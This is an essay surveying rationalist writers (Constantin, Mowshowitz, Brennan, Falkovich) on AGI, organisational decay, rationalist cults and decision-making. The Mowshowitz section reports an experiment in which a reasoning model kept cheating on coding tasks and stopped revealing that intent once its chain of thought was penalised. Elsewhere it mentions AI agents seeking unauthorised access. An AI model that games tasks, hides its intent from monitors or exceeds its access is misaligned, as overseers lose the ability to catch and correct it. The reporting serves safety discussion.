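In *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer* (April 2023), Constantin granted that a superhuman machine with its own goals would be very dangerous and that making its goals safe would be hard, but she doubted that anyone was close to building one. She argued that a real agent needs a model of the world, must be able to work out what its actions would cause, and must keep its goal when that model changes. A chess engine trained on one board notation generally can't play from another, while a person sees at once that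 it is the same game. She concluded that nobody knew how to build a machine that pursued goals coherently and persistently, and expected this to remain true for more than ten years.

Readers on LessWrong disputed several of these steps. One pointed out that video games give an AI an easy way to practice acting and seeing the consequences, so it could learn about causes from them. Another said that engineers could easily connect a chess engine to a vision network and have it play from photographs. Constantin's defenders answered that the engineers would then be supplying the understanding that the engine lacked. A third reader accepted her timeline for the sake of argument but still thought she should be worried, because ten or fifteen years may not be long enough to solve alignment if it is as hard as she allowed.

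The objection that best anticipated Constantin's change of mind came from a commenter, who argued that investment would keep growing and would draw talented people towards whatever abilities were missing. About a year later, in *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew her main premise and wrote that the industry would sooner or later build minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are". She had assumed that pursuing AGI by an unfashionable route would ruin a researcher's career, and that nobody would pay to train robots with AI when ordinary industrial robots were cheaper. Then the robotics company Figure AI raised $675 million. She now argued that many individuals are indeed lazy or conformist, but that the groups that overcome those faults win when there is a fortune to be made by building the most powerful technology.

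The first of two remaining doubts was whether AI could invent physical things without experiments. Constantin thinks papers and diagrams leave out too much for an AI's designs to work the first time. She offered to bet that no drug would reach clinical trials unless someone had tested it in vitro, meaning outside a living body, before testing it on animals. The mathematical results of 2026 don't bear on this, since a proof needs no laboratory and she had already exempted pure mathematics. Her bet is a poor measure of AI's ability, though, because tests on cells are so cheap compared with clinical trials that companies would probably keep doing them even if an AI's designs nearly always worked.

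Constantin's second doubt was about agency. She thought the AI models of the time lacked something that people and other mammals have, possibly including awareness of their own existence, and that an AI would need it to pursue self-protection or resources robustly. The evidence has since moved against her. In the July 2026 break-ins, OpenAI's agents sought access that nobody had given them, which was dangerous whether or not they were self-aware. She could fairly reply that one episode falls short of the lasting pursuit of resources she had in mind.

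Constantin reached no conclusion about whether AGI would be a disaster. She wondered, for example, whether customers and markets would in effect breed AI systems to be friendly, as natural selection shaped the human brain. She wrote that she still wasn't worried on an emotional level, and that she mostly sympathized with developers over the activists who wanted regulation.

### Mowshowitz on slack and mazes

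Mowshowitz had used selection to explain the opposite result, large organisations that grow worse at their jobs. His explanation depends on slack, which his post *Slack* (2017) describes as the absence of binding constraints on what a person does. After being laid off, someone with six months' savings can turn down a bad employer or retrain, while someone who spends every month's pay on rent and food must take the first job on offer. Time and attention can provide slack too, and Mowshowitz argues that people who run out of it lose the ability to plan ahead and often to be honest. Alexander's *Studies on Slack* (2020) qualifies this by arguing that relentless competition prevents improvements that bring no benefit until the last of several steps, but that without any competition nothing weeds out bad ideas.

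Mowshowitz's *Immoral Mazes*, a series of posts from around the start of 2020, describes places where slack has vanished. Its main source is *Moral Mazes* (1988), by the sociologist Robert Jackall, who interviewed managers at American companies in the early 1980s. A company can judge a salesperson by sales and a chief executive by profits, but a middle manager depends on so many other people that nobody can tell what the manager contributed. Nearly everyone at that level is competent, so promotion depends on appearances, alliances and avoiding blame rather than on competence. A manager who gives up family, friends and scruples to work on these has an advantage over one who holds something back.

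Each extra layer of management repeats the selection. Suppose one junior manager in ten will sacrifice everything, and doing so doubles the chance of each promotion. After five promotions, such people make up 78% of the managers at that level. They then reward people like themselves, and holding anything back becomes riskier for everyone below.

Mowshowitz accepts the obvious objection that companies run this way should eventually lose to better ones, but he thinks mazes spread when bailouts, regulation or sheer size keep old organisations alive. The evidence is a more serious problem, because Jackall studied only a few firms, and managers' stories about who got ahead can't show how much ruthlessness helped. The argument plausibly explains why tall hierarchies decay, but the effect could as easily be a tenth as large as the doubling in the example above.

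### From Covid to a weekly account of AI

Mowshowitz began writing weekly posts on the Covid pandemic in 2020, combining case numbers with criticism of the institutions that were meant to respond. *Simulacra Levels, Moral Mazes, and COVID-19 with Zvi Mowshowitz* (Jarvis, 2020) is an interview with him about both the pandemic and moral mazes. Three years later, in *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit*, Greenberg (2023) was still asking him about mazes and about things and their symbols, as well as about AI.

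By then Mowshowitz had moved the weekly format to AI. The first issue appeared in February 2023, just after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some of its users. Number 197 came out on 3 December 2026, so he has hardly missed a week. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with a summary of the main events and links to separate posts on the largest, including a review of OpenAI's latest model. Many short sections follow, each with a joking line beside its heading. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects everyday uses of AI, and the next section collects failures. Later sections cover benchmarks, deepfakes, copyright, hacking and jobs. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has many of the same headings, so regular readers can go straight to one subject.

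New readers have a harder time. One LessWrong commenter said they had never enjoyed a post by Mowshowitz because it took so much effort to tell the jargon from the filler, but they found the ideas worth it. Sheon Han's complaint about unedited rationalist prose fits these posts well. Because the posts appear weekly, much of the work also dates quickly. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Google largely invalidated his review of its Gemini 4 Argon model by announcing a stronger model two weeks later.

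### Mowshowitz on extinction and regulation

Mowshowitz thinks AI could well kill everyone and the danger may be near. In *AI #195* (2026), he wrote that AIs able to do all remote work or overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added, "We also might not." A week later he was thankful that humanity did not yet seem doomed.

He also worries about what would happen if alignment succeeded. In number 197 he opposes "handoverism", the view that people should give the future over to AI. He argues that even a superintelligence that did what its makers intended would create strong pressure to let it decide everything, and that every known way of resisting looks worse in some respect. He finds it "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one without a plan for this, especially since he sees no reason to think that anyone could align it. Readers who would trust an aligned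 AI more than governments may not mind a handover, so he needs to argue separately for keeping people in charge.

Mowshowitz does not generally favor regulation. He founded Balsa Research, a think tank that has campaigned to repeal the Jones Act, which restricts shipping between American ports, and to make it easier to build housing. But he supports regulating AI because he thinks a mistake with the most powerful models could be impossible to undo. In 2024 he read California's bill SB 1047 and supported it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic harms and take precautions, but the governor vetoed it. Unlike Constantin, Mowshowitz has sided with those who want to slow down the leading laboratories.

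### Training on the evidence

His most practical warning to those laboratories came in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025). Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and developers read these thoughts to catch cheating. Mowshowitz says developers should never penalise a model for mentioning a plan to cheat in its reasoning. The model might respond by giving up cheating, but it might instead keep cheating and stop writing about it, and developers could then no longer catch it by reading its thoughts. He says they should train on the final result only.

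Mowshowitz was responding to an experiment at OpenAI. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) took a model that cheated on programming tasks, had a second model read its reasoning, and penalised the first when that reasoning showed an intent to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the intent.

Training a model to keep something out of its answers may also teach it to keep the same thing out of its reasoning, because the same network writes both. This could happen even if the developer doesn't train the reasoning directly.

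## Ozy Brennan's Thing of Things and Jacob Falkovich's Putanumonit

Ozy Brennan and Jacob Falkovich write mostly about private life, including gender, mental health, dating and money. Brennan, whom older sources list as Ozy Frantz, often warns readers that clever arguments can mislead them. Falkovich is more hopeful and thinks people who learn to reason better can become happier and richer.

### Two tests from Thing of Things

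Brennan ran an intellectual Turing test about social justice, a subject on which each side often accuses the other of attacking positions that nobody holds. Such a test checks whether people understand a view they reject. Participants write as if they held their opponents' beliefs, and readers try to tell these entries from sincere ones. The idea dates from 2011, when it was called the "ideological Turing test". Wright, in the newsletter *Brain Lenses*, says the test is meant to examine how people engage with those who disagree with them about fundamental things.

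A score in such a test means little unless we also know how often readers believe the sincere writers. A 65% pass rate for impostors is impressive if readers believe 70% of the sincere writers, but poor if they believe 95%. Supporters of social justice are better judges of imitations of their view than critics are, because critics may accept a caricature that matches what they expect. Even with supporters judging, a good mimic can pass by picking up the right vocabulary without understanding why anyone finds the view convincing.

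Brennan tests a personal goal by asking whether a dead person could meet it better. A dead person never upsets anyone, and someone with the goal of not upsetting people can always get closer to it by doing less and seeing fewer people. Apologising after hurting a friend is a better goal, because only a living person can do it. The test can't be a strict rule, because a dead person also never drinks, and an alcoholic still has good reason to want not to drink.

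### Three groups that went wrong

Brennan's August 2025 article for *Asterisk*, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, examines the harm that the rationalist community's own ideals can do. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. The article draws on interviews with ten people associated with such groups and concentrates on three of the groups.

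| Group | What it was | Belief that Brennan blames | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizians | A loose group of vegan anarchists | A version of decision theory that says to escalate whenever threatened | Links to six violent deaths |
| Leverage Research | An independent research organisation | One theory can explain the whole mind; later, "demons" can pass between minds | Breakdowns, and factions fighting through occult rituals |
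| Black Lotus | A camp at the Burning Man festival | Everyone is selfish and hides it | Sexual and drug-related coercion, and lasting distrust |

Brennan traces part of the trouble to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding posts. They implied that there was an art of better thinking and that anyone who learned it could help shape humanity's future. Brennan says this isn't true. The idea appealed most to people with serious problems, some of whom wanted an authority who would remake them and give them a part in saving the world. People without money or other friends also found it harder to leave once a group turned bad.

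Most of Brennan's interviewees said their group's beliefs had done the damage, whereas many academics think cults control people through threats and lost sleep and use beliefs as an excuse. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual methods. Together, these ideals remove the protection most people get from ignoring their own odd conclusions. Brennan's evidence includes a man who is accused of killing a witness against the Zizians and seems to have had little contact with their leader beyond reading her blog. But the Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan admits that any account of how the group worked inside is speculative.

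The article's best evidence comes from within Leverage. Its research groups with practical aims, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while the worst groups spent up to ten hours at a time "debugging" one another's minds. Since they all belonged to the same organisation, the difference suggests that practical work gave people a check on their beliefs, though steadier people may also have chosen the practical projects. Brennan advises treating long, tense conversations about the group's own feelings as a red flag, keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and having friends outside the community.

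### Fear of AI in Brennan's account

Many rationalists expect AGI very soon and think it will cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort. Brennan argues that this pressure makes it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, while few people have the skills for AI research or policy. Some people without those skills attach themselves to any project that might help. Others spend hours trying to fix the depression or procrastination that they believe is stopping them from saving the world. The high stakes can also be flattering. The Zizians and some Leverage researchers felt they were among the most important people who had ever lived.

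Brennan takes the danger seriously and counts early warnings about AI among the things rationalists got right. Brennan asks the community to be honest with newcomers about their chances of a job in AI safety, and to stop treating lives spent on other things as pointless. Brennan also advises readers to believe an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that nothing else matters. That advice is awkward for a community whose case for AI risk had several abstract steps, as Grace's criticism of it showed. The rule seems more useful for deciding how far to act on an argument than for deciding whether it is true.

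Readers disagreed about how much the article explained. On the technology forum Hacker News, a thread with the same title, *Why are there so many rationalist cults?*, drew more than 580 comments in ten hours. One reader praised the original research and regretted that most of the early replies were knee-jerk mockery. Another thought it was almost the only fair treatment of the subject, and that this was because a rationalist had written it for what was more or less a rationalist magazine. A more critical reader saw nothing special in rationalists being right about Covid by agreeing with the World Health Organization, or in their thinking it a bad idea to build Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, called the article fascinating and used it to argue that the Zizians were not a complete anomaly, though most rationalists were appalled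 by them.

Neither Leslie's argument nor Brennan's title shows that rationalists form more such groups than other people do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists were only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with a philosophical motive gets more attention than an ordinary one. Half a dozen cases, with no count from a comparable community, aren't enough to tell whether the interviewee was right.

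### A spreadsheet for choosing a partner

Falkovich's motto is that a guessed number is better than no number. His best-known example is the 2017 Putanumonit post *How to Choose a Goddess (Using a Spreadsheet)*, about choosing between two women he was dating. He built a decision matrix, a table that scores each option on several attributes, multiplies each score by the attribute's importance and adds up the results. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduces him as the man who brought such tables to the *Economist* and the *New York Times*.

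Falkovich started by listing what he wanted, using a CFAR exercise called goal factoring, in which one imagines an option with every feature on the list and asks whether one would be content with it. For example, a car buyer who lists only cost and travel time should be content with a cardboard box that teleports people to work after half an hour. A buyer who wouldn't be has left something off the list. Falkovich ended up with 15 characteristics in five categories, and set his scales by rating former girlfriends and female friends.

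Weights have to refer to a definite difference. A buyer can compare saving $1,000 with cutting one second off the acceleration time, but asking whether price matters more than acceleration makes no sense. Falkovich divided 100 points among his categories: 27 for everyday friendship, 27 for mutual attraction and admiration, 8 for fitting into each other's social lives, and a combined 38 for physical attraction and plans for the future. He kept his scores private, so the example below uses invented scores from 1 to 5 and splits the 38 points evenly between the last two categories.

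| Category | Weight | A's score | B's score | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday friendship | 27 | 3 | 4 | 81 | 108 |
| Mutual feeling | 27 | 4 | 4 | 108 | 108 |
| Future plans | 19 | 3 | 4 | 57 | 76 |
| Physical attraction | 19 | 4 | 3 | 76 | 57 |
| Social life | 8 | 5 | 3 | 40 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | | | 362 | 373 |

B wins by 11 points, but moving 10 points of weight from friendship to physical attraction would put A ahead by 9, with no new information about either person. A narrow win therefore means very little. Falkovich's own result was more robust. He had expected the scores to be close, but the woman he thought was slightly behind came out far ahead, mainly on friendship and the future. He chose her, and they were engaged by the time he wrote the post.

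Falkovich warns that a table can't help someone who has already decided, because the numbers will "magically" support the choice and make it harder to reconsider. He recommends agreeing on a decision rule in advance, though he didn't do so himself. He also scores every option on one attribute before moving to the next, since rating one option all the way through tends to let a general liking for it raise every score. Overlapping attributes are also a danger, because someone who lists "funny", "good company" and "shares my interests" may count the same pleasant evening three times.

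He thought mutual feeling deserved 50 points but cut it to 27 because he knew much less about what the women felt than about what he felt. The cut was sensible because unreliable scores should be pulled towards the average, and a lower weight has the same effect on the comparison.

Falkovich says it is hard to tell whether the table swayed his decision or just cleared his mind. He can't know how the other relationship would have gone, so the happy outcome doesn't show that the table led him to a better choice than his instincts would have. The exercise clearly made him consider friendship and the future when, by his account, infatuation was crowding them out.

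### Whether rationality can be trained

Falkovich credits rationality with large improvements in his finances, friendships, love life and mental health. He defended the broader claim that it can improve people's lives in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (December 2019). The essay opens by imagining a world where people have forgotten that basketball can be practised. Scholars there explain why players miss, but nobody tries to shoot better. Falkovich thinks psychologists treat reasoning the same way.

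His most awkward opponent was Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose research on biases underlies much of the Sequences. Falkovich describes an interview in which Kahneman went through one bias after another and said of each that people don't get better at avoiding it. Falkovich replies that Kahneman mostly taught undergraduates about biases, and that reading about a skill isn't the same as practicing it.

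Scott Alexander, the other sceptic, accepted that rationalist thinking helps people make good predictions but doubted that it does much for their success in life. He guessed that the correlation was closer to 0.1 than to 1. Falkovich answered that 0.1 would be enormous. In Alexander's reader survey, the correlation between income and having come from LessWrong was −0.01. When Falkovich raised every rationalist's income by 25% in the data, the correlation rose only to 0.02. To reach 0.1, he would have had to triple their incomes. An income gain that would delight any individual could therefore go unnoticed in the survey.

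Falkovich is right that the survey is too crude to detect a 25% gain, but that also means it can't show that one exists. A result of −0.01 is about what we would expect if training did nothing. Falkovich also assumes that people improve by 3% a year and that the gains compound, which would make a student three times better by 55. But most skills, including basketball, improve quickly at first and then level off.

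Alexander and Falkovich even graded the same facts differently. LessWrong's users were discussing Bitcoin in early 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents. Of the Slate Star Codex readers who had come from LessWrong, 15% later reported making more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency. Alexander gave the community a C for missing such an easy chance. Falkovich gave it an A, because at most 1% of Americans had done as well and many of the readers had been too young or too poor to invest. A fairer comparison would be with other people who spent their days on technology forums, but neither man had that figure.

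In a long comment under the post, Alexander objected that rationalist techniques are not practice, and that someone who wants to sell more should go out and sell. He argued that people have wanted money, status and love for thousands of years, so any trick a few bloggers could find by thinking should have been common knowledge long ago. He added that self-help of this kind resembles therapy, where specific techniques seem to matter less than one would expect, and that advice about sex and money attracts charlatans.

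Falkovich replied that nobody has much incentive to help others find love, since even dating apps earn more from people who stay single. Another reader offered implementation intentions as a counterexample to Alexander's historical argument. These are plans of the form "when I get home, I will put on my running shoes". They are very simple and seem to work well, yet psychologists described them clearly only in the 1990s. Alexander admitted that this might be a case where he was wrong. By the end he had also agreed that the community had improved his life, through friends and through sound ordinary advice such as buying index funds. The remaining, smaller disagreement is over whether special mental exercises add anything to good company and good advice.

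Falkovich later said that readers should pair the essay with *The Treacherous Path to Rationality* (October 2020), because the first is an open invitation and the second has the opposite mood. The later essay starts from the community's success with Covid and discusses what keeps everyone else from embracing rationality. He thought the two together gave a more balanced idea of whom the training suits.

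### Covid as evidence

That success included one of his own posts. Falkovich published *Seeing the Smoke* on 27 February 2020, thirteen days before the World Health Organization called Covid a pandemic. As summarized on Putanumonit, the post asks why everyone was waiting for permission to act on worrying information that was widely available. The title recalls the smoke-filled room Yudkowsky wrote about in 2017. Falkovich urged readers to prepare, and he was right. The Hacker News reader who thought rationalists had merely agreed with the World Health Organization was unfair about masks, which the organization didn't recommend for the general public until June.

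Falkovich thinks rationality is for moments like this. In a comment on LessWrong, he wrote that he often asks himself what he would have done as a rich Jew in Vienna in 1936. He expects to face at least one decision that serious in his life, and regards February 2020 as practice for it.

One success should only slightly raise a doubter's confidence in rationality training. Suppose training that works makes an early warning twice as likely as training that doesn't. Someone who gave training a 20% chance of working should raise that to about 33%. Even a factor of two may be too high, because people who already worried about human extinction would have noticed a new virus with or without training. A fair test would also count false alarms, which people forget more easily than successes.

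Predicting the pandemic also doesn't bear on the question Falkovich and Alexander had argued about, because Alexander had already granted that rationalists could be good at predictions. Brennan observes that the clearest cases of rationalists being right concern events in the outside world, not human nature. If so, *Seeing the Smoke* is better evidence for trusting rationalists about epidemics than about dating.

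### Falkovich at an AI company

Putanumonit has published little about AI. By June 2026 its index listed 29 posts under rationality and 25 under love, but only two under artificial intelligence and two under alignment. But in *Cult Writing*, posted on 26 May 2026, Falkovich announced that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab had hired him as a writer (Putanumonit, 2026). He joked that his old field, banking regulation, blew up the world economy every few decades, and that he had now joined an industry "so exciting we're definitely not going to blow the world up".

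Falkovich had offered to volunteer at Inkhaven, a residency where bloggers must publish 500 words a day or leave. By his account, the LessWrong team turned him down because they didn't want to work with an employee of an "AI capabilities company". He argued that every technology company is now trying to make some AI better at something and suggested that the team write down which capabilities they considered dangerous, but he got no answer.

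The request was fair, because a rule that covers anyone who improves any AI would exclude much of the software industry. But a list would be hard to write, because developers often can't predict which abilities a more capable general model will have, and the skills that make a model useful for harmless work can also make it dangerous. Falkovich hopes to help train a model that coaches people to write well, and has begun a series of posts on writing and AI.
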